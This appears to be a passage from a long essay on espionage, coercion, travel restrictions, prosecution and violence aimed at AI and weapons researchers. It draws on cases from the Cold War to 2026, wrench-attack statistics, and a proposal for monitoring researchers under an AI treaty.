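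FBI agents arrested the engineer on 9 October, and he has pleaded not guilty. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment of 27 October includes no charge of trade secret theft or espionage.

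In a 23 November filing, prosecutors also alleged that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September, and that many of these concerned possible trade secrets. They said he had frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government and gave investigators access to his phone, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). The court released him, and in early December prosecutors asked to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

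Expatriates often have contact with officials of their own country, and this proves little unless we know what they discussed or exchanged. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. But it also said he planted the device only a few days before staff found it. If prosecutors are right that the recordings cover all of September, someone recorded meetings there for weeks before anyone noticed.

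### Why every count is too low

When someone copies a company's document, the company still has the original, so it may have no reason to look for a thief. Google found Ding's uploads because he uploaded more files from China and pitched his startup at a public event. A more cautious engineer with the same files might have resigned and flown home undetected, and the theft would not have appeared in any statistics. Elicitation is even harder to count because it leaves no log, and a researcher who enjoyed the conversation may never realise that the other person was stealing information.

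Even when victims discover a theft, some keep quiet to protect their reputation or to avoid discussing the secret in court. The number of proven thefts is therefore a lower bound, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is. A rise in reported approaches may mean only that more people have learned to recognise them. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, warned that the country's AI research is a high-priority target for hostile states but that academics' awareness of the risk is patchy, according to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*. If so, many British researchers who receive an approach will not report it.

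The known cases are also a skewed sample. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center calls China the broadest and most active espionage threat to the United States. That may well be true, but if American investigators look hardest at China, they will also find the most cases there. Allegations can overstate theft, because some are false and several prosecutions of scientists have collapsed. A count of convictions for AI-related economic espionage would have included seven against Ding in July 2026 and none in September.

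## Coercion by foreign states and criminals

A researcher may never notice that a friendly stranger has stolen her ideas, but coercion is harder to miss because a threat only works if she knows about it. Her response then partly determines whether the coercer gets what they want.

### What a coercer needs

A coercer needs leverage, the power to harm something the victim cares about, such as her family, freedom or reputation. The victim must find the threat credible and be able to do what the coercer demands. The coercer also needs a way to check that she has done it, or she could pretend to comply.

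The gang that wants the login of Ana, the mathematician at an AI company, meets all four conditions. It has found her brother and can threaten to hurt him, and a photograph of his front door makes the threat credible. Ana can comply because her account can access the servers that store the model weights. The gang can check her answer in seconds by trying the password.

For the threat to work, Ana also has to believe that giving in will help. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the gang will hurt her brother if she refuses, and a 50 per cent chance if she complies. Handing over the login then reduces the risk to him by only 10 percentage points. A blackmailer who keeps the compromising photographs has a similar problem, because the victim knows he can make further demands.

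Ana's employer can make it impossible for her to comply alone by requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. But this protects her only if the gang knows about it. Otherwise, the gang will threaten her brother anyway, and may not believe her when she explains. Some shops put up signs saying that staff can't open the safe. An AI company could similarly announce that no single employee can copy its models, without revealing how the controls work. The gang could still threaten two people at once, but that takes more effort and doubles the number of people who might call the police.

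Knowledge is harder to take away than access, since Ana can't forget her proof. Publishing the proof, once that is safe, makes it less valuable to a coercer, but again, this protects her only if the coercer hears about it.

### From subtle pressure to force

Some of the clearest writing on how states pressure researchers comes from computer security. Guerrero-Saade (2016), in *The ethics and perils of APT research*, a paper he presented at the 2015 Virus Bulletin conference, discusses people who investigate hacking by governments. He was then at the security company Kaspersky Lab. When such researchers publish a report on a spying operation, they can ruin it. He lists nine things the agency behind the operation might do to them:

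1. subtle pressure
2. appeals to patriotism
3. bribery
4. compromise and blackmail
5. legal trouble
6. threats to their livelihood
7. threats to their ability to live in places the agency can reach
8. threats of force
9. killing

The list runs from civilised to unscrupulous, but an agency need not start with the most civilised option. Guerrero-Saade expects it to choose whatever will most reliably keep its operation running and deniable. He also warns against treating all intelligence services alike, since some routinely do what others would never accept.

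Guerrero-Saade describes blackmail over secrets, debts or past mistakes as requiring few resources. It also makes the researcher an accomplice, who helps to deceive colleagues for fear that they will find out, and this cooperation becomes a new secret. Security companies are often strict about whom they hire, so an intelligence agency can end a researcher's career by leaking that he worked for it, or by inventing such a link. If the researcher is a foreigner living in the agency's country, the agency can have his residence permit revoked, which may separate him from his family. Guerrero-Saade thinks killing a researcher does little to solve the agency's problem and would appeal only to brutal services with little creativity.

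Most of these agencies want the researcher to stop publishing. This demand is easy to enforce because anyone can comply with it, and the agency can see whether the report appears. A state that wants a method explained has to find someone who can explain it, and then work out whether the explanation is true.

The paper names no victims and gives no counts, so its scale lists possibilities without showing how often each occurs. In an article carried by the security site Packet Storm, Guerrero-Saade said that blackmail had been an issue for certain researchers, who for obvious reasons would not speak up. Other researchers told the reporter that they had heard similar stories. *Long-Term Strategy Needed When Analyzing APTs* (Kovacs, 2015) describes one analyst who did speak publicly. He said that while he was studying Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, an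 intruder entered his home and left a rubber cube bearing the words "take a break". The message contained no explicit threat, but the intruder had shown that he could get in. The account does not establish who he was or whether a state sent him.

Guerrero-Saade doubts that personal caution can defeat an intelligence service, because a researcher has to turn up for work, report to managers and use a real name. He expects the agency to take an interest in the researcher's company first, and wants companies to appoint a strategist who can negotiate with such agencies before the agencies turn to individuals.

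### Relatives, secrets, travel and abduction

A government that cannot reach a researcher living abroad may still be able to reach her parents. In 2017 people working for the Chinese government flew an 82-year-old man from China to New Jersey to press his son, a former official whom China accused of corruption, to return. Someone later left a note at the son's home saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison. A jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over the campaign in 2023. The son was not a scientist, but the same pressure could work on one. Almost anyone can also meet a demand to return home, and officials can easily check whether they have.

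The best-known cases of blackmail with compromising material come from the Cold War. In 1954 the KGB, the Soviet security service, photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men. This was then a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union, so he could not report the blackmail without incriminating himself. Although he was a junior employee, he handled documents that the Soviet navy wanted, and he gave the KGB naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. Employers can reduce a blackmailer's leverage by promising to help staff who report blackmail, whatever the secret.

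Detaining a travelling researcher can put pressure on a government as well as on the researcher. In 2016 Iran arrested a Princeton graduate student who had come to read historical archives, and a court sentenced him to ten years for spying. Iran released him in December 2019 in exchange for an Iranian stem-cell scientist, whom the United States had arrested on arrival in 2018 over exports of biological material. The student was valuable to Iran because of his nationality, so replaceability would not have predicted his arrest. Travel precautions therefore matter even for researchers who know no secrets.

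Abduction is much rarer. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* in London photographs and a description of the site's secret weapons work. While the newspaper was checking his story, an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, befriended him and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her. Other agents drugged him there and took him to Israel by sea. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent nearly 12 of them in solitary confinement.

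Vanunu boarded the plane willingly, and Israel used force only at the end. An invitation to another country can be the most dangerous part of an approach, even when nobody has made a threat. The abduction did not keep the secret, because the newspaper already had the photographs and published them days after he disappeared, but it let Israel punish him and perhaps deter others. His captors worked for his own government, which could have used simpler methods had he been in Israel, such as prosecution or an exit ban.

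### Attacks on cryptocurrency owners

No one counts coerced researchers, but several organisations count attacks on people who own cryptocurrency, digital money that the owner controls with a secret key. Like Ana, an owner may be the only person who can unlock something valuable. People in the field call these attacks "wrench attacks", after a webcomic in which two characters discuss getting past encryption by threatening the owner with a $5 wrench.

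Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) call *Investigating Wrench Attacks* the first comprehensive study of these attacks, which they define as physically targeting owners to take their cryptocurrency by force or by threatening force or harm. They found 105 attacks that met this definition in news articles from December 2014 to October 2023. Most of the articles came from a list kept by a cryptocurrency expert. Ten interviews with victims and experts produced another 11 attacks, and a search of more than 150 million forum posts found only three.

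The news reports included 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings, 23 robberies and six murders. The attackers got what they wanted in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six was unclear. Some attacks failed because the victim refused, gave false login details or had no money in the wallet. In two cases the victim had already made the transfer, but the exchange storing the victim's cryptocurrency held large payments for 24 hours, which left time after the attack to cancel the transfer and save the money.

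Several interviewees said they were unlikely targets because they owned little. The researchers disagree, because attackers often assume that anyone in the industry owns a lot. The researchers suggest designing wallets that can produce false proof that they are empty. This might save some victims, but if attackers learn that such wallets exist, an owner who really has nothing will find it harder to convince them of that.

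Ordekian and colleagues also found that victims had told the police about only two of the 11 attacks described in interviews. Some feared that reporting would reveal that they owned cryptocurrency and attract more attackers. The sample is too small to give a reliable reporting rate, but it suggests that most cases never become public.

More recent counts show a sharp rise. The security company CertiK (2026) verified 52 attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. Its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* gives a total of 72 for 2025, 75 per cent more than in 2024. France has the most cases. *France : les « crypto-enlèvements » explosent, 135 faits recensés depuis 2023* (Doğansoy, 2026) gives French prosecutors' figures for the country, and *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (The Block, 2026) gives those of Chainalysis, a company that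 traces cryptocurrency payments.

| Who counted | Where | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | Worldwide | About 41 | 72 | 52 by the end of June |
| CertiK | France | No figure | No figure | 33 by the end of June |
| Chainalysis | France | A handful at most | 19 | 30 by mid-year |
| French prosecutors | France | 18 | 67 | 47 by 24 April |

In 2025 the prosecutors counted almost as many cases in France as CertiK counted worldwide. The prosecutors may use a broader definition, but the comparison suggests that lists built from public reports miss most attacks, even in a country where the subject is often in the news. The rise is probably real, since all three counts show it.

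Chainalysis thinks the most likely cause is stolen data. A tax official in the Paris area allegedly sold files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners, including their addresses and holdings. CertiK also points to data breaches in France, along with the country's visible cryptocurrency industry. If they are right, this is the danger that commentators feared after the theft of the American vetting files, except that the buyers were criminals seeking money.

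Attacks have become more common but succeed less often. According to Chainalysis, 67 per cent of attempts led to a payment in 2024, 49 per cent in 2025 and 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. The company attributes the fall to a wave of less carefully targeted attacks in France. Attackers can still injure victims who are unable to pay.

David Balland is a co-founder of Ledger, a French company whose devices protect cryptocurrency keys from hackers. In January 2025 kidnappers took him and his partner from their home in central France and held them in separate places. The kidnappers sent another co-founder a video of Balland's severed finger and demanded a ransom, according to *Mother and daughter captives rescued by passerby in France's latest crypto-linked kidnapping* (Bairin and Stockwell, 2026). Police freed Balland the next night and his partner the day after. The co-founders' side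 had paid part of the ransom, but the authorities traced and froze almost all of that money, according to Bloomberg Law's *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed After Kidnapping* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports ten arrests.

The kidnappers harmed one person to put pressure on another, a tactic that has become common. Chainalysis found that attackers targeted relatives or acquaintances of the cryptocurrency owner in 25 to 30 per cent of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. In France the share was above 40 per cent. Bairin and Stockwell describe a February 2026 case in which kidnappers held a French magistrate and her elderly mother in a garage for 30 hours. They sent a photograph of the magistrate to her partner, who worked at a startup with a cryptocurrency business, and threatened to mutilate her if he did not pay. He went to the police instead. The women escaped after a neighbour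 heard them banging on the garage door, and nobody paid a ransom.

### Why know-how is harder to extort

A cryptocurrency owner can transfer coins in minutes, and the attacker can confirm on a public ledger that they have arrived. He then has no further use for the victim. Someone who wants a researcher to explain how to train an AI model has to keep up the threat for weeks or months and needs experts to judge her answers. She can leave out a step, and much of what she knows may be hard to put into words. Even honest answers take time to check; the *Sunday Times* spent weeks verifying Vanunu's account, although he was cooperating. A longer threat also gives the victim more chances to tell someone.

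Far more people want cryptocurrency than technical know-how. Any criminal can spend stolen coins, but few could use or sell a method for making computer chips. The number of wrench attacks, in which criminals use violence or threats to steal cryptocurrency, is therefore a poor guide to how often anyone will coerce a researcher for know-how.

Some of what researchers hold is easy to test, like a coin. A thief can test a password by using it and stolen model weights by running them. Ana's method is also unusually easy to test. An intelligence service could give her an encrypted message whose contents it already knew and see whether she could read it. Success would prove that she had a working method, though not that she had explained all of it. The figures on cryptocurrency owners are more relevant when a kidnapper wants a ransom from a well-paid researcher.

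Publicly documented cases of a foreign state or criminal gang coercing an AI researcher for their knowledge are very rare, if any exist. Underreporting could explain part of this, since most of the wrench attack victims in the interviews did not go to the police, and a researcher who has given in to blackmail has even more to hide. But a kidnapping like Balland's involves dozens of police officers and is hard to keep out of the news. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that violent coercion of AI researchers has been rare so far, but only weak evidence that blackmail or quiet visits to researchers' parents have been rare.

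## Control and punishment by the researcher's own government

A government can stop one of its own scientists from travelling by adding her name to a list at the airport, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have to threaten or abduct her. Her government also knows where she lives, its orders are usually legal under its own laws, and it may pay her salary. Carrigan found that successful nuclear programmes mostly relied on a country's own scientists, so that country also has the most to lose when one of them leaves.

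Officials may fear that a researcher will reveal a secret, willingly or under pressure. They may want to keep a rival from using her skills even if she knows no secrets. Some punish one scientist to frighten the rest, and some have decided that nobody should do her kind of research.

### Secrecy orders

The mildest measures restrict an invention and leave the inventor free to travel. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency objects, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, limits an order to one year in peacetime but lets agencies renew it indefinitely. An inventor who knowingly publishes anyway can be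 imprisoned for up to two years and fined up to $10,000.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's own counts:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 |
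| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 |

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, but none applied to a private inventor. Many were fairly mild. Of the new orders, 145 blocked only disclosures that would amount to an illegal export, a type described in a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025). Another 94 required the inventor to treat the application as classified.

Secrecy orders can stay in force after they are no longer needed. A patent application for a cipher device, filed in 1936, was not granted until 2000, when the device was long obsolete. Outsiders can't easily judge whether an order is justified because the government has not released its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists noted after the 2018 figures were published.

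Inventors can claim compensation. The agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But it is hard to prove that an invention would have sold well when nobody was allowed to see it. One couple spent years fighting orders on their method of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The government eventually lifted the orders and paid them $63,000, though private inventors rarely get anything.

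The Act has little effect on AI research because it applies only to people who file for a patent. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret does not apply to patent it, and a mathematician with a new proof normally sends it to a journal instead.

### Losing access to one's own work

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to her country, known as a *deemed export*. Permanent residents are exempt. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that for anyone else, the employer may have to apply for an individual licence, enclosing a résumé so that officials can judge the risk that she will pass the technology on. The employer must keep her away from the controlled work until they decide. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

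Chip makers and defence contractors have been subject to export controls for decades, and on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to AI models. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and says the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter contained threats of criminal and civil penalties but no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

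Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening (Kahn 2026, *Fortune*). It also locked out its foreign staff. A second letter on 26 June let them use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off limits until 30 June, when the department withdrew the remaining controls (Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

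According to Axios, the administration acted after Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and it thought Anthropic had not taken the concerns seriously. Its complaint was about the models, and nobody publicly accused a foreign employee of anything. Foreign employees lost access because the rule is based on citizenship.

Ana, the hypothetical mathematician, is also a foreign citizen. A similar letter could bar her overnight from the model that helped her, but she would keep what she had already learned from it, so the lockout would protect later discoveries better than the one she had already made.

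The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but Just Security warns that the government could impose the same restrictions on any laboratory's next model. It also cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A ban by nationality would affect fewer of them, because many have since become citizens or permanent residents and some were always American. Rep. Liccardo wrote in a 2026 letter to the Commerce Department on frontier model export controls that the action raised important questions for the wider American AI industry.

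### Travel approval and exit bans

By February 2025 Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was essential. Timsina (2025) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the United States would have them detained as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a basis, since Canada had arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei in 2018 at Washington's request.

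In March 2025, insiders said that DeepSeek employees working on AI models had to hand in their passports. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it was unconfirmed how many of the company's roughly 130 employees this affected and whether the company or the government had ordered it. Who gave the order matters because an employee could escape a company rule by resigning.

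A year later, in March 2026, China barred the two co-founders of Manus, a maker of AI agents, from leaving the country. They had moved the company from China to Singapore and sold it to Meta for about $2 billion. China's economic planning agency summoned them to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them about the ban. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. The founders faced no formal charge and could travel within China, according to FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*.

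In April the agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Manus resumed independent operations in September with its founding team in charge, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The article does not mention whether the two founders may travel. They had lived abroad and travelled to Beijing willingly, as Vanunu had flown to Rome.

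In May 2026, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, said that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. Some private-sector engineers had previously only had to report their trips. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state-owned firms, but officials now also chose whom to restrict by how important they thought a person was to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

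Two further measures came in the autumn. Border rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that threaten national security can also be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the internet regulator said the rules do not target ordinary travellers. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) then reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, which gives executives a strong reason to return if their families cannot join them abroad.

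Apart from the published border rules, nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse a request. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the system an exit ban in practice, with no review by a judge. That description is accurate for anyone who is refused permission to travel, but the system is closer to surveillance if officials approve most trips within days.

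Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance, alleging that he had been a communist, which he denied. When he tried to go to China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They then ordered his deportation but would not let him leave, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He spent five years under surveillance, largely confined to the Los Angeles area.

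In 1955 the United States let Qian Xuesen go during talks with China about American prisoners, and he went on to lead the development of China's missiles. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, reportedly called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country ever did. China also had Soviet help and would probably have built missiles without Qian, though more slowly. Delaying his departure from 1950 to 1955 could make some of his knowledge outdated, but it did not reduce his ability to train engineers and organise a programme, which was at least as useful to China.

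### Prosecution in the United States and Russia

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. Its 77 cases had at least 150 defendants, according to a December 2021 MIT Technology Review analysis cited by The Daily Northwestern (2025). About three quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction by then. This figure makes the programme look somewhat worse than it was, because some cases were still pending and some defendants were out of reach abroad.

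The cases against academics were weaker. Law360's *Overheated* reports that prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, most over errors in government paperwork or alleged false statements, and that more of these cases ended in dismissal than in conviction. Outside the universities, the Justice Department had obtained four convictions or guilty pleas from 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade secret theft by September 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021).

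In January 2021, more than ten federal agents came to an MIT professor's home, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. Prosecutors accused him of hiding ties to the Chinese government, but dropped the charges a year later because they could no longer prove them (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops case against MIT professor accused of hiding ties to China* (2022)). Prosecutors also accused a chemistry professor in Kansas of concealing a part-time job at a Chinese university. Thomas (2022) recounts in *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* that the judge acquitted him of fraud because prosecutors had not shown that he meant to deprive anyone of anything. An appeals court overturned his one remaining conviction, for a false statement, in 2024.

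The US Department of Justice ended the China Initiative in February 2022. By then it had affected many scientists who had not been charged. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. Some 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened researchers may have been more likely to respond, and most people who think about leaving stay. However, publication records show that departures rose by about 75 per cent after the Initiative began. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably explain some of that increase, so the prosecutions probably caused only part of it.

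Russian prosecutors have charged scientists with treason. Since 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, has arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound) at one institute in Novosibirsk. President Putin has often boasted of Russia's hypersonic missiles. In 2024 courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov, then 77, to 14 years in prison and the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk, to 15. The third man later received 12 and a half years.

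The trials were closed to the public, so outsiders have seen little of the evidence. People familiar with Shiplyuk's case told Reuters that it concerned a 2017 conference in China, and that he said the information was already freely available online. In an open letter in 2023, the men's colleagues wrote that the institute had checked their papers and talks for restricted material and found none. They said that they no longer knew how to do their jobs, since any article or talk might lead to a treason charge, and that their best young staff were leaving science.

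Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist in the same city, had lectured to Chinese students. His family said the FSB had approved the lectures. In June 2022, FSB officers took him from a clinic, where he was being treated for advanced pancreatic cancer, and flew him to Moscow. He died two days later.

If the families and colleagues are right, official approval offers little protection, because the state can later decide that the approved material was secret. An American academic could avoid a China Initiative charge by filling in every form correctly, but the only sure precaution for a Russian hypersonics researcher is to stop speaking to foreigners, and the FSB may intend that result.

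### Execution and death in prison

Iran hanged Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist, on 6 August 2025. The authorities accused him of giving Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues in the strikes that June, according to Ynetnews' *'Dead men walking'*, which cites the Telegraph. State television broadcast a confession, but human rights groups say Iran often obtains such confessions by torture. Israel's success in finding the scientists suggests that someone had informed on them, but it does not show that Vadi did.

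His surviving colleagues now live under close control. Most have moved with their families to safe houses in Tehran or villas on the northern coast, and people with no link to the nuclear programme have taken over their teaching. The move probably protects them from another Israeli attack, but it also lets the state watch them, and a scientist who wanted to leave the programme would find it hard to say so.

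An earlier case shows how risky returning can be. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. American officials said he had come willingly and provided information, while he said American agents had abducted him. He went home to his wife and son in 2010, and Iranian officials welcomed him at the airport as a hero. The government soon imprisoned him, and in 2016 it hanged him for spying.

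A government may also persecute a scientist whose work it needs. Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet plant geneticist, travelled through dozens of countries and built one of the world's largest seed collections, hoping to breed better crops and end famine. His work in genetics contradicted the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who promised Stalin quicker results. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940 while he was collecting plants in Ukraine and interrogated him for hundreds of hours. A court sentenced him to death for sabotage and spying, but the state later commuted the sentence to 20 years in prison. He died of starvation there in January 1943.

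Vavilov had no weapons to sell or secrets to betray. The state used the foreign contacts that had made his seed collection possible as evidence that he was a spy. The model of target selection would not have identified him as a target, because it assumes that an attacker knows the value of a person's knowledge. Stalin's officials thought Vavilov's knowledge was harmful, and Soviet biology took decades to recover.

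### Monitoring researchers under an AI agreement

A government may also restrict researchers in order to slow research it considers too dangerous. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how countries that had agreed to such a halt could check that the others were complying. He lists 28 possible methods, several of which focus on individual researchers.

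Inspectors could interview "high-risk" researchers, those relatively likely to carry out important banned work, and use polygraphs as an extra check. Monitoring software would run on their work devices. If that was not enough, the researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Agents could also pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who would agree to join.

Scher's reason for monitoring people as well as computers is that inspectors could not find every cluster of eight advanced AI chips, whereas he estimates that only tens of thousands of people, perhaps fewer, have the skills to advance the most capable systems. He cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than such a cluster provides. Monitoring people also has precedents. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview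 staff, and the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraphs, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening.

These are proposals for a treaty that does not exist, and Scher thinks some of them may prove undesirable. He warns that bad actors could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. To reduce abuse, the researcher's home country might oversee interviews, and an international judge might have to approve searches. The first safeguard would do little to protect a scientist who fears her own government. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are better than interviews for finding secret projects, and he prefers automated checks inside declared laboratories because they can expose less private information.

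The register of high-risk researchers would itself be dangerous, because foreign intelligence services could use it to find recruits and extremists could use it to find targets. The theft of the American vetting files shows that governments cannot always keep such records safe. The case for monitoring people also weakens as AI systems do more of the research. Scher expects that a secret project may eventually need only computing power, and interviewing researchers would then do little to uncover it.

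### Liberty and lost talent

Governments can argue that some of these controls are the only way to keep tacit knowledge in the country once an engineer like Linwei Ding has booked a flight. Travel limits can also protect researchers, and might have prevented the arrest of the Iranian stem-cell scientist who was detained on arrival in the United States.

This argument is strongest for people who know something rare that will soon be out of date. If an AI method spreads to competitors within a year, a six-month restriction on the few people who understand it secures much of the benefit. A permanent one adds little secrecy but restricts the researcher for the rest of her career. Yet neither the reported Chinese approval system nor the June letter to Anthropic had an end date.

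Civil libertarians object that the state is punishing people who have done nothing wrong. The Manus founders lost their freedom to travel although they had not been charged with a crime, and restrictions can extend to a chip executive's spouse, who may never have seen a chip design. American secrecy orders are easier to defend because a public statute governs them. An official must decide each year whether the order is still necessary, and the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation in court. These protections are weak, but someone on an unpublished travel list may be unable to find out even why she is on it.

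Even a government that cares little about liberty has to consider how its controls affect researchers who are not yet subject to them, since students and foreign recruits can avoid the country or the field. The Straits Times notes that China's rules may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, as saying that for keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks". It is too early to measure whether he is right about China's AI companies, because most of the people the rules deter will never apply for a job there.

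## Killing and capture by foreign states

Several governments have kidnapped or killed an enemy's weapons scientists. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark call this *scientist targeting*. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, they report nearly 100 instances between 1944 and 2025. They count cases in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to try to stop an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction, so the figure is not limited to deaths.

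At least four countries have killed or captured scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union have carried out some. The article names only four of these programmes: Germany's, Egypt's, Iraq's and Iran's. Scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran have been the most frequent targets since 1950.

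### From the German bomb to the Iraqi supergun

During the Second World War, physicists on the American bomb project feared that Germany was ahead of them. Frazier recounts that one of them urged Robert Oppenheimer to consider having a German scientist assassinated. In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had instructions to shoot Heisenberg if he seemed close to building a bomb. Berg heard nothing to suggest this and did not shoot.

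Allied troops captured Heisenberg in May 1945. Britain held him and nine colleagues in a country house for six months and secretly recorded their conversations. The Germans had never built a working reactor, so shooting Heisenberg would not have stopped a German bomb. The Soviet Union took other German scientists back to its own territory to work on its bomb. A state that captures a scientist can use their skills as well as deny them to an enemy.

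In the early 1960s German engineers were building rockets for Egypt, and Israel's Mossad tried to frighten them into leaving. The head of a Munich company that supplied the programme disappeared. One parcel bomb maimed an engineer's secretary, who had opened his post, and another killed five Egyptian workers. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two men who had threatened an engineer's daughter to make him come home. The arrests embarrassed Israel, and its intelligence chief resigned. West Germany later offered jobs to many of the engineers. Most of them left Egypt, and the job offers may well have influenced them more than the bombs did.

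Yahya El-Mashad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer, worked for Iraq, which was buying a reactor from France. In June 1980 someone beat him to death in his Paris hotel room. Many people suspect Mossad, but nobody has stood trial. Jordan and Whitlark write that Mossad also allegedly bombed the home and firm of an Italian engineer in 1980 as a warning to other Europeans who were helping Iraq. Israel destroyed the reactor in an air strike in 1981. Iraq then built up a secret uranium enrichment programme, which employed thousands of people by 1990.

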